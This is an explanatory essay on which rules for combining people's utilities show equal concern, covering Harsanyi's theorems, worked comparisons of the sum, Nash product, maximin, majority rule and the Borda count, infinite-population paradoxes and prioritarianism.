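# Which ways of combining people's utilities show equal concern for each person

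## What individualism and equal concern require of an aggregation rule

An aggregation rule takes information about how good each option is for each person and turns it into a single ranking of the options, or a choice of one of them. Adding up everyone's benefits is one such rule, and majority voting is another. Economists and philosophers use these rules to work out when one state of society is better than another. AI developers need them whenever they train one model on the judgements of many people who disagree.

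Individualism requires that the overall ranking depend only on what is good for individuals, and equal concern requires that each person count equally. People who accept both still favor rules that rank the same options in opposite orders, largely because they disagree about what equal concern requires.

### Utility and risk

Utility is a number for how good an option is for one person, which can differ from what that person wants. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, treat utility as an index of lifetime well-being and allow that people's actual preferences may depart from it because of irrationality, altruism or lack of information. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, similarly allowed readers who distrust people's actual choices to substitute the preferences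 those people would have with perfect information and perfect logic.

Many options have uncertain outcomes. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and expected utility theory is the standard account of how to rank prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to show how the theory derives utilities from attitudes to chance. In their example, a person likes bananas best and coconuts least, and these are given the utilities 1 and 0. If she finds a strawberry for certain as good as a gamble that yields a banana with probability 0.7 and a coconut otherwise, the strawberry has utility 0.7. If she finds an apple as good as a gamble with a 0.4 probability of a banana, the apple has utility 0.4.

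Suppose she is offered a coin toss between the strawberry and the apple. Under the theory, she can replace each fruit with the gamble that is equally good for her, so the toss is as good as a half chance of the 0.7 gamble and a half chance of the 0.4 gamble. Her total chance of a banana is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is the utility of the toss. In general, the utility of a prospect equals its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Since bananas and coconuts were arbitrary endpoints, the zero and the unit of the scale are also arbitrary, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

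The theory rests on four axioms, including completeness, transitivity and continuity. Completeness means that any two prospects can be compared. Transitivity means that a prospect which equals or beats another also equals or beats everything that the other one does. Continuity means that if three prospects are ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and another is worse.

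The remaining axiom, independence, is the most important. It requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. If a strawberry is better for someone than an apple, then a coin toss between a strawberry and a coconut is better for her than one between an apple and a coconut, because the two tosses differ only in whether she might get a strawberry or an apple. Harsanyi singled out a version of this axiom as the decisive one for making utility more than a rank order.

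### What individualism requires

Harsanyi later called this demand an "individualism postulate". It gives no weight to what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values" (quoted by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk). Blackorby and colleagues call principles of this type "welfarist". A welfarist can value freedom or autonomy, but only for what it adds to people's lives.

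Under risk, the usual formal statement of individualism is ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. "Ex ante" means "beforehand", so how good a prospect is for each person depends on their expected utility before chance settles the outcome.

Suppose three people have utilities on a common scale (a large and disputed assumption), and there are four options: A (60, 60, 5), B (52, 52, 52), C (50, 50, 60) and D (35, 35, 100). A coin toss between A and D would give persons 1 and 2 an expected utility of 47.5 each, and person 3 an expected utility of 52.5. Option C gives everyone more than that, so C is better than the coin toss by ex ante Pareto. Ex ante Pareto doesn't rank B above the toss, because B gives person 3 only 52, half a point less. It also doesn't rank any of the four options against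 each other, because in every pair persons 1 and 2 do better under one option and person 3 does better under the other.

So the principle settles only cases in which nobody loses. It also allows gross favouritism. If we multiply person 1's utility by ten before adding, A comes first with 665. If we do the same for person 3 instead, D comes first with 1,070. Both weighted sums satisfy ex ante Pareto, since a gain for anyone still raises the total. Harsanyi noted that his postulates do not exclude different weights on different people's utilities, so any reason to exclude them has to come from equal concern.

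### Three readings of equal concern

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that the most fundamental right is "the right to equal concern and respect" (quoted in EBSCO's summary of his work). He distinguished treating people as equals from equal treatment, in which everyone gets the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) illustrates the difference with a court that sends every defendant to prison for a year, guilty or innocent. Such a court treats the defendants equally but not as equals.

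In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) reached the much-debated conclusion that if he had enough of a drug to save either one stranger or five, he would toss a coin. Using Dworkin's words, he wrote that equal chances seemed to him to "best express my equal concern and respect for each person". Derek Parfit replied a year later, also appealing to equality, but to argue that numbers do count: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, compares the two passages and argues that equality supports neither conclusion over the other.

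In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, Nagel plausibly argued that utilitarians, defenders of individual rights and egalitarians all assume that people are moral equals, but differ over what in each person deserves equal weight and how to combine the weights. The rights view limits what one person may do to another and does not rank outcomes, so it supplies no aggregation rule of the kind at issue here. For rules that do rank outcomes, the three main readings of equal concern are that an outcome's rank stays the same if people swap utility levels, that an equal gain counts equally whoever gets it, and that the worse off have a stronger claim.

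The formal version of this minimal reading is anonymity, which requires the overall ranking to stay the same when people swap utilities. For example, if persons 1 and 3 swap their utilities in every option, A becomes (5, 60, 60) and D becomes (100, 35, 35). The sum that counts person 1 ten times violates anonymity because it ranks A highest before the swap and D highest afterwards.

Anonymity allows rescuing one person before another because of what that person will do for others. William Godwin argued in 1793 for pulling an archbishop out of a fire before a chambermaid because thousands would benefit from the archbishop's writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether this treats the chambermaid as an equal, but Godwin's argument is consistent with anonymity. The benefits enter the ranking through the utilities of the thousands, and it makes no difference which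 of the two people holds the archbishop's position.

Muñoz points out that Kenneth May, who gave axioms for majority rule in 1952, used "anonymous" and "egalitarian" as synonyms. If equality means only anonymity, it is a weak requirement, and even unanimity rule meets it. Under unanimity rule, one option ranks above another only if everybody prefers it, and otherwise the two tie. The rule is anonymous because each person has the same veto. But it is not responsive. A rule is responsive if, when two options tie, a change in one person's preference towards one of them makes that option win. A and D tie under unanimity rule, and they would still tie if person 2 came to prefer D. Muñoz likens Taurek's position to unanimity rule and Parfit's to majority rule, which is responsive. He treats responsiveness as a further commitment that an egalitarian can reject.

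Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger condition than anonymity, which they call the Principle of Impartiality. It requires two outcomes to be equally good whenever one can be turned into the other just by reassigning the same levels of well-being among the same people. Majority rule satisfies anonymity but violates this principle. For example, two out of three people prefer (20, 30, 10) to (10, 20, 30), so majority rule ranks it higher even though both outcomes contain the same three levels.

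**On the utilitarian reading, an equal gain counts equally whoever gets it.** Moving from B to D takes 17 each from persons 1 and 2 and gives 48 to person 3. The gain exceeds the combined loss by 14, so D is better. It does not matter that two people lose and one wins, or that the winner ends up far above the others. Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual is no more important than the good of any other. Nagel describes the utilitarian method as a kind of majority rule in which each person's vote is weighted in proportion to the size of the interests at stake. On this reading, a person can lose every such vote and still have counted fully.

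B and D also show why some resist the reading. B is perfectly equal, while D contains more utility but spreads it unevenly. The philosopher Carl Knight uses similar cases to argue, against Dworkin, that equality and utility are distinct values that can conflict. He adds that one of the two aspects of Dworkin's own principle of equal concern appears to support utility. If Knight is right, appealing to "equal concern" will not settle the choice between B and D, even for someone who takes the phrase from Dworkin.

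**The worse off have a stronger claim.** On Nagel's account, the egalitarian ranks people's needs by urgency and gives preference to the most urgent, regardless of how many people have less urgent needs. Nagel doubted that a plausible theory could ignore numbers completely. Prioritarianism is more moderate. It counts a benefit for more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a benefit to the worse off.

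"In absolute terms" means that the strength of a person's claim depends on their own utility level, not on how far it is from anyone else's. Separability is a similar formal condition. It requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the utility levels of people the choice doesn't affect. The sum of utilities satisfies separability because an unaffected person adds the same amount to each option's total.

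Maximin, which ranks options by the worst-off person's utility, can rank two options differently depending on the utility of someone the choice doesn't affect. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 can have either 40 and 70 or 50 and 50. If person 3 has 60 either way, maximin favours the equal split. If person 3 has 30 either way, the worst-off person has 30 under both options, so the options tie. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and so on, so it favours the equal split in both cases. The tie-break also matters for individualism. Maximin ranks (60, 60, 52) level with (52, 52, 52), although the first is better for two people and worse for nobody. This violates Pareto, which leximin satisfies.

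### How five rules rank the four options

The Nash product ranks options by the product of people's utilities, measured from a fixed zero. Majority rule ranks one option above another if more people prefer the first than prefer the second. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, and adds the points across voters. In one example, persons 1 and 2 rank the options A, B, C, D from best to worst, and person 3 ranks them D, C, B, A.

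| Option | Utilities | Sum | Nash product | Lowest utility (maximin) | Majority contests won | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 5 | 125 | 18,000 | 5 | **3** | **6** |
| B | 52, 52, 52 | 156 | 140,608 | **52** | 2 | 5 |
| C | 50, 50, 60 | 160 | **150,000** | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 35, 35, 100 | **170** | 122,500 | 35 | 0 | 3 |

Majority rule and the Borda count choose A, maximin chooses B, the Nash product chooses C and the sum chooses D, so every option comes first under at least one rule. The Borda count ranks the options A, B, C, D, and the sum ranks them in reverse. In each of the six pairs, persons 1 and 2 prefer one option and person 3 prefers the other, but person 3 has more at stake than the other two combined. For example, persons 1 and 2 each get 8 more from A than from B, while person 3 gets 47 less.

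Neither voting rule takes account of that 47, because both use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Person 3's utility in A could be 51 instead of 5 and the result would be the same. The rules therefore fit neither the utilitarian reading of equal concern nor priority for the worse off. A defender can reply that if nobody can compare the size of one person's gain with another's, rank orders are all the information there is.

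The Nash product selects an option between those selected by maximin and the sum because it depends on proportional changes. From C to D, persons 1 and 2 each lose 30 per cent of their utility and person 3 gains two thirds. The product falls to about 82 per cent of its previous value (0.7 × 0.7 × 5/3 ≈ 0.82), even though the sum rises by 10. A given gain raises the product more when it goes to someone with lower utility. In option A, raising person 3 from 5 to 10 would double the product, while giving the same five points to person 1 would raise it by about 8 per cent. If anyone's utility is zero, the product is zero, and gains to the others do not change it.

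All five rules are anonymous. If two people swap all their utilities, every total, product, minimum and vote count in the table stays the same. Anonymity alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

A strict version of individualism excludes slightly more. Blackorby and colleagues show that, for rules that must handle every possible set of utilities, welfarism is equivalent to two conditions. The first is that two options are equally good if each person has the same utility in both. The second is that the ranking of any two options depends only on information about those two. The Borda count violates the second condition. If person 3's utility falls from 60 to 40 in C and from 100 to 30 in D, B overtakes A by 7 points to 6, even though nobody's utility in A or B has changed.

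Someone who accepts the Principle of Impartiality has a reason to reject majority rule too, along with the verdict for A that majority rule and the Borda count both give. But impartiality and Pareto together still don't rank the four options. Sorted from lowest to highest, the utilities are (5, 60, 60) in A, (52, 52, 52) in B, (50, 50, 60) in C and (35, 35, 100) in D. Pareto and impartiality would together make one option better than another if its sorted list were at least as high in every place and higher in some place, but this isn't true of any pair. The choice between B, C and D depends on how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another, and settling that requires a further premise. Harsanyi looked for that premise in the axioms of expected utility.

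## The case for adding utilities

Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem, which he published in 1955, has three premises. Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the overall ranking satisfies the same axioms, and ex ante Pareto links the two. If all three hold, one prospect is better overall than another exactly when it has the higher weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, write the conclusion as

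W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here p is a prospect, W(p) is its overall utility, Uᵢ(p) is its expected utility for person i, and aᵢ is the positive weight on that person's utility. The constant b doesn't affect the ranking. Harsanyi's first version used a weaker form of Pareto, on which two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. That form allows negative weights, so a benefit to someone could make a prospect worse overall. Ex ante Pareto is stronger and excludes negative weights.

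### A proof with fruit

None of the premises involves adding one person's utility to another's. The philosopher John Broome, who did much to popularise the theorem, remarked that the sum arises "from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore give a proof for two people that uses only fruit and coin tosses.

Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana again has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is a, which means that an apple is just as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is s, defined the same way. We want to find x, the overall utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where a banana for each is 1 and a coconut for each is 0.

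The proof starts by comparing two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated toss | Ann: apple; Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut; Bob: coconut |
| Anti-correlated toss | Ann: apple; Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut; Bob: strawberry |

In both tosses, Ann has a half chance of an apple and a half chance of a coconut, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry and a half chance of a coconut. So the tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. By ex ante Pareto, they are equally good overall.

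We now need values for the two outcomes of the anti-correlated toss. In the first, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. The apple is as good for Ann as her gamble between a banana and a coconut, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so by ex ante Pareto we can replace the apple with the gamble. Let w be the overall utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. The gamble yields that outcome with probability a, and otherwise yields a coconut for each, which is worth 0, so its overall utility is aw. Let v be the overall utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. By the same argument, the second outcome, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, is worth sv.

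Since the overall ranking satisfies expected utility theory, the overall utility of a fair toss is the average of its two outcomes. The correlated toss is worth 0.5x, and the anti-correlated toss is worth 0.5aw + 0.5sv. The two are equally good, so

x = aw + sv

The weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities are w and v, which add up to 1 because a banana for each has an overall utility of 1. If a is 0.6, s is 0.7, w is 0.4 and v is 0.6, then x is 0.24 + 0.42 = 0.66. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the argument extends to larger groups and to people with different best and worst outcomes.

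The two tosses also help explain why other rules conflict with the premises. One way to apply the Nash product to prospects is to work out the product in each outcome and then take the expected value. With the numbers above, the correlated toss scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the anti-correlated toss scores 0 because somebody always ends up with a coconut. Scoring the tosses differently violates ex ante Pareto. Multiplying people's expected utilities instead gives both tosses the same score but violates independence. A banana for Ann alone and a banana for Bob alone both have a product of 0, yet a coin toss between them has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under the axioms, a toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them. Maximin faces the same dilemma.

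Defenders of these rules can still reject a premise. The correlated toss leaves Ann and Bob about equally well off however the coin lands, while the other toss guarantees that one ends up much worse off than the other. Some critics accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. The economist Peter Diamond objected to independence.

### How secure the theorem is

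The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, which he did not state until 1992. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the original proof as mistaken and credits later authors with various proofs that avoid the problem. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem holds even without the assumption, but the algebra in the proof is then less intuitive and the weights may not be unique.

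Other work relaxes the premises. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops the two axioms in its title and still obtains a sum for finite populations, although the terms of that sum are more general than ordinary numbers. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of Pareto produce a rule close to a weighted sum. This matters in practice because real decision procedures are unlikely to satisfy Pareto exactly.

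A more serious limitation is that everyone must use the same probabilities. Suppose Ann is 80 per cent sure it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 80 per cent sure it won't. They consider a bet, which Ann wins if it rains and Bob wins if it doesn't, that raises the winner's utility by 10 and lowers the loser's by 12. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so by ex ante Pareto the bet is an improvement. But if both have equal weight, the total falls by 2 whatever the weather, so the bet lowers the expected sum at any probability of rain. Mongin and Pivato present the general result. If two people have different utility functions but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, Pareto and expected utility theory can hold together only if their probabilities are identical. The theorem is therefore most convincing when everyone knows the odds, as in roulette.

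### Equal weights need a shared scale

The theorem allows weights of 0.01 and 0.99 as well as 0.4 and 0.6. The weights also depend on the units. Ann's unit is arbitrary, so we can double all her utilities, but we must then halve her weight to keep the same overall ranking. We can therefore always choose units that make every weight equal to 1. Harsanyi later did this, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies the choice.

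An unweighted sum can therefore hide favouritism. In the previous section, counting person 1 ten times put A first among the four options. A plain sum gives the same ranking if we write person 1's utilities as 600, 520, 500 and 350 instead of 60, 52, 50 and 35. Person 1 would still rank every prospect the same way, so the individual rankings would not reveal the change.

Anonymity rules out unequal weights only if the same number represents the same level of well-being for everyone. On such a scale, if Ann had more weight than Bob, swapping their utilities could reverse the ranking, as it did when person 1 counted ten times.

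Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the shared scale from their Principle of Impartiality, together with the assumption that we can compare levels of well-being between people. Take any two levels, low and high. By the principle, it is equally good for Ann to be at the low level and Bob at the high one, or the reverse. If we build the weights into the utilities, then

u_Ann(low) + u_Bob(high) = u_Ann(high) + u_Bob(low)

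So moving from low to high raises Bob's utility by as much as Ann's. Since this holds for any two levels, their utility functions differ at most by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. The philosopher Bradley adds the qualification that impartiality makes the weights equal "when it is meaningful in this framework". It is not meaningful unless utilities can be compared between people. Some economists instead normalise utilities, for example by making everyone's scale run from 0 to 1, but that choice needs its own defence.

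### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had already sketched another argument in 1953, one that builds in equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. He counted one option as better overall than another if the observer would prefer it.

The impartial observer theorem, as Mongin and Pivato state it, relies on three assumptions. First, the observer's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, even for gambles over whom to be. Second, the overall ranking of options matches the observer's ranking when each option gives the observer an equal chance of being each person. Third, when the observer imagines being a particular person, the observer prefers whatever that person prefers, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance. An option's value to the observer is then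 the average of people's utilities. The average ranks the four options as the sum does, so the observer picks D despite a two-thirds chance of ending up with only 35.

The political philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", to defend maximin. He denied that people who don't know their place in society should assign probabilities to it. Harsanyi relied on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the controversial rule that someone with no information should treat the possibilities as equally likely. If each observer instead forms their own probabilities of being each person, different observers will generally arrive at different weights. Mongin and Pivato object to stipulating equal chances as a moral requirement, because the purpose was to derive impartiality from ignorance with as few moral premises as possible.

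The observer also needs to compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof, the observer places being Ann with a banana and being Ann with a coconut on the observer's own scale, and does the same for Bob. These placements determine how much each person's utility counts. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can empathise this fully. Someone might imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's traits, but presumably not all of them. And if observers set aside all their own preferences, it's unclear who is making the judgement.

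Harsanyi thought the observer theorem revealed more about the nature of morality, but that the aggregation theorem had "much weaker—almost trivial—philosophical assumptions". The aggregation theorem therefore better supports adding utilities, even though it needs a separate argument for equal weights.

### Whether these utilities measure well-being

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the numbers added up in Harsanyi's theorems are derived from attitudes to risk. The economist Amartya Sen argued from 1969 onwards that these numbers might not match people's well-being, and the economist John Weymark developed the point in a 1991 survey. Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case.

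Suppose someone would rather have $500 for certain than a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing. Her utility function must then rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. Mongin and Pivato explain that this inequality only restates her choice, so it doesn't follow that the first $500 does her more good than the second. If her utilities are all positive, cubing the utility of every prospect would leave her ranking of them unchanged. The original numbers are special only in that the utility of a prospect equals the expected utility of its outcomes.

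Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example in which everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, total well-being is the same, but total utility is about 3.2. All of Harsanyi's premises hold, yet the resulting view is prioritarian about well-being. Similarly, if the numbers in the earlier table of four options measured well-being and utility were its square root, the sum of utilities would narrowly favour C (21.89) over D (21.83).

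Utilitarians can use Bernoulli's hypothesis to close the gap. It claims that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it offers at least as much expected well-being. Utility would then rise in a straight line with well-being. But Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight, since it means that a 50-50 gamble between doubling one's well-being and losing all of it is as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given the theorem and impartiality, the correct attitude to risk in well-being must be the same for everyone, and risk neutrality seems privileged because of its symmetry. This reason is rather thin, since a shared attitude of mild caution would fit the premises just as well.

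Broome's own answer, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves has developed, is that well-being may have no precise amounts until we define them. Warehouse workers can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but whether one is twice the size of the other depends on whether "size" means height, surface area or volume. Similarly, we may know that one life is better than another without there being a fact about how much better. We could then use attitudes to risk to define the amounts, and utilitarianism would be true on that definition. But this gives a prioritarian who measures well-being in some other way no reason to change their mind.

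Other measures also rely on contestable assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state are as good as one year in a better state, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. Asking how many people must receive a small benefit to match one large benefit assumes that well-being adds up across people, which is the point in dispute. So relying on a contestable assumption does not by itself count against the risk-based measure.

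Mongin and Pivato conclude that both sides have claimed too much. The axioms don't establish that these utilities measure well-being, but showing that they don't would take a separate argument, and economists have since proposed additional axioms that would connect the utilities to well-being. Even without that connection, the theorem links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. If people should be neutral about risk to their own well-being, the overall ranking must be utilitarian. A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises must therefore hold that individuals should be cautious about such risk. The economist Marcus Fleming derived an additive rule without using probabilities, but it is also open to question whether his utilities measure well-being.

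### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thought utilitarians apply to society a principle that suits only a single life. It makes sense to put up with pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. That reason is missing when one person suffers so that another can benefit.

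This describes the impartial observer theorem fairly well, since a single imaginary chooser treats everyone's lives as possible outcomes of one gamble. It describes the aggregation theorem poorly, because the proof keeps Ann's and Bob's rankings separate throughout.

But critics also object to the conclusion, however utilitarians reach it. The philosopher Robert Nozick complained that a person used for the benefit of others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". In the move from B to D, persons 1 and 2 get nothing in return for their losses. Utilitarians can reply that a strict demand for compensation would also condemn taxing the rich to help the poor. It would in effect give everyone a veto, as unanimity rule does. In *One by one*, Steuwer instead takes separateness to require considering each person's point of view separately, and argues for limits on aggregation rather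 than a veto.

Another complaint is that adding utilities treats people as replaceable containers of well-being. Suppose a rescuer has enough antivenom for only one of two dying people, who would benefit equally from it. If she cares only about the total, she might be as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens, which seems a terrible attitude to have towards them.

The utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the view doesn't require it. On his account, Ann's well-being and Bob's well-being are distinct ends, equally important and each worth wanting for its own sake. The rescuer should feel torn, and it is fitting for her to regret the death of the person she couldn't save. Similarly, an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others, and still mourn the one that burned. We can weigh two goods against each other without regarding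 one as a replacement for the other.

Chappell's reply fits the aggregation theorem well, because the theorem starts from what is good for each person, through ex ante Pareto, and reaches the total only in its conclusion. The reply answers the charge that utilitarianism treats people as replaceable. But it only changes how a utilitarian should feel about losses. She should still accept the same losses, so D still ranks above B, and anyone who rejects that verdict needs a different objection.

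Treating people's goods as distinct ends also raises a doubt about equal weights. If Ann's good and Bob's good are different things to care about, it might matter which of them has the better life. In *Impartiality, Anonymity, and Caring Who* (2025, listed on PhilPeople), Muñoz denies that being impartial commits us to what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality. He argues that such a principle rules out both partiality and "caring who is who". If he is right, defending the principle takes more than an appeal to impartiality.

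### Infinitely many people

Equal weights run into a different problem if there are infinitely many people. Physicists take seriously the hypothesis that the universe is infinite in volume, and if it is, there are almost certainly infinitely many people. Pareto can then conflict with anonymity even without risk, which *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) treats as a basic result of the field. Suppose one person lives in each house of a row that stretches endlessly in both directions. Everyone to the right of a certain point has utility 1 and everyone else has 0. If each person instead had the utility of their neighbour on the right, one person would rise from 0 to 1 and nobody would lose, so the new outcome is better by Pareto. But it only rearranges the old utilities, so the two outcomes are equally good by anonymity. We could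 avoid this conflict by limiting anonymity to swaps among finitely many people.

That restriction is not enough under risk. Working in Harsanyi's individualistic tradition, Nebel argues in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (*Noûs*, 2026) that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others.

A short argument from Harsanyi's premises leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there are infinitely many people and an agent cares equally about all of them, so that a cake for any one person adds 1 to overall utility. With everyone else's situation held fixed, the theorem implies that cakes for a million people add a million. By ex ante Pareto, cakes for everyone are better than cakes for any finite number of people, so their utility would have to exceed every finite number. But continuity requires that some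 gamble with a small chance of cakes for everyone, and otherwise none, be worse than one cake for certain. A one-in-a-million chance of cakes for everyone is better than the same chance of cakes for two million people, which has an expected utility of 2 and so is already better than one certain cake. The same reasoning works for any chance above zero. The agent can avoid the contradiction by giving people shrinking weights that add up to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but then she cares about some people far more than others.

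An obvious response is to drop continuity. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, describe a case that causes problems even without it. A hotel's infinitely many guests are divided into a Red Team and a Blue Team. Each team has a first cohort of 2 people, a second of 16, a third of 512 and so on, with 2^(n²) people in the nth. There are two games.

In One Team Wins, a coin toss selects a team, and then someone flips another coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, everyone in the nth cohort of the selected team gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, nobody gets a cake if the first flip is heads. Otherwise, if the first heads comes on flip n + 1, everyone in the nth cohort of both teams gets a cake.

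Each member of the nth cohort has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of a cake in either game. The games are equally good for everyone, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. But One Team Wins always produces more cakes. If the first heads comes on the first flip, it produces 2 cakes and the other game produces none. If the first heads comes on the second flip, the numbers are 16 and 4, and if it comes on the third, they are 512 and 32. If more cakes are better, One Team Wins is certain to turn out better, so it should rank higher by statewise dominance, the principle that a prospect certain to turn out better is better.

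Hong and Russell generalise the case to views that don't simply count cakes. They need only Pareto, dominance, a weak principle about risk for individuals, and the assumption that benefits to any finite group could be outweighed by benefits to some other finite group. They call all the consistent responses "quite radical". In *Problems for Impartiality*, Russell (2022) finds a similar conflict in a case about suffering across endless generations, and seriously considers giving up impartiality. He notes that the problem is particularly hard for utilitarians who rely on Harsanyi's argument, because Pareto and dominance are central to that argument.

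Nebel concludes that, on the individualistic approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative, meaning that what is best can differ from one agent to another. One natural argument for this starts from the shrinking weights. If nothing about the people determines who gets the larger weights, the weights may have to depend on who is doing the caring.

None of this undermines equal weights in a group of fixed, finite size. With n people, a cake for everyone adds exactly n to overall utility, a finite number, so continuity causes no difficulty. The hotel paradox disappears too. Suppose each team has only its first cohort, making four guests. One Team Wins produces 2 cakes if the first flip is heads and none otherwise. Both Teams Can Win produces 4 cakes if the first heads comes on the second flip and none otherwise. Neither game is better in every case, and each has an expected total of one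 cake. Russell cautions, however, that some of the problems he discusses return if the future is finite but we don't know how long it will last.

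## The case for giving extra weight to the worse off

A utilitarian gives a benefit the same weight whoever receives it, but many people think equal concern requires giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off. If we can spare either of two strangers the same hour of pain, and one has had a much harder life, they think that stranger has the stronger claim. They will also object to ranking D (35, 35, 100) above B (52, 52, 52) by total utility, because choosing D means persons 1 and 2 lose 17 each so that person 3, who was no worse off than them, can have 100.

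Utilitarians already have a reason to move money from rich to poor, since a dollar usually does more for a poor person. As Blackorby and colleagues note, a rule can ignore how utility is distributed without ignoring how income is. Critics of summing utilities think that a given gain in utility also matters more when it goes to someone who has less utility. Buchak, in *Relative Priority*, quotes Parfit's summary of their view, which is that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance".

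### The transfer principle

The economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton gave the idea a precise form in their work on income. Under the transfer principle, an outcome gets better when we take some utility from one person and give the same amount to someone worse off, as long as the recipient ends up no better off than the giver and nobody else's utility changes. Starting from D, we could move 17 from person 3 to person 1, which gives (52, 35, 83), and then another 17 from person 3 to person 2, which gives (52, 52, 66). The total stays at 170, so the sum ranks all three outcomes equally, but each step is an improvement under the transfer principle.

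A weaker version says only that such a transfer never makes things worse. The sum satisfies it because the transfer leaves the total unchanged. Together with Pareto and the Principle of Impartiality, even this version ranks A (60, 60, 5) last. If persons 1 and 2 each transfer 8 to person 3, A becomes (52, 52, 21), and raising person 3 by another 31 gives B. Similar steps lead from A to C (50, 50, 60). For D, person 1 transfers 25 to person 3, which gives (35, 60, 30). Raising person 2 to 100 and person 3 to 35 then gives the same three levels as D.

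So majority rule and the Borda count, which both put A first, conflict with a principle that utilitarians and their critics share. But the transfer principle doesn't rank B, C and D, because the more equal of any two has the lower total. To rank them, we need to know how much total utility is worth giving up to help the worse off.

### Prioritarianism

Prioritarians convert each person's utility into a measure of its moral value and add up the results:

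W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g always rises, but more slowly as utility increases. The square root is a simple example. Adding up the square roots of people's utilities gives the narrow win for C over D that we saw earlier (21.89 to 21.83), with B on 21.63 and A on 17.73. Moving from C to D takes 15 units of utility from each of persons 1 and 2, which lowers the sum of square roots by 2.31, and gives 40 to person 3, which raises it by only 2.25.

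Under prioritarianism, a person's contribution depends only on their own level. This distinguishes it from the view that inequality is bad in itself, which Buchak represents as total or average utility minus a penalty for inequality. Suppose we lower person 3 from 60 to 50 in option C, so that everyone is equal but nobody has gained. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must call this an improvement in one respect. Parfit called the objection to this implication the levelling-down objection. A prioritarian can deny that the change is an improvement in any respect, which fits individualism better.

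Buchak accepts the prioritarian's motives but objects to the function g. Imagine that Ann is the only person in the world, and that rising from 100 to 200 would do her exactly as much good as rising from 200 to 300. A stranger who cares only about Ann should presumably have equally strong reasons to help her in either case. But a prioritarian gives the stranger a stronger reason in the first case, so the stranger's reasons differ from Ann's own even though nobody else is involved. (Under risk, some versions of prioritarianism can even recommend choosing against Ann's interests on her behalf.)

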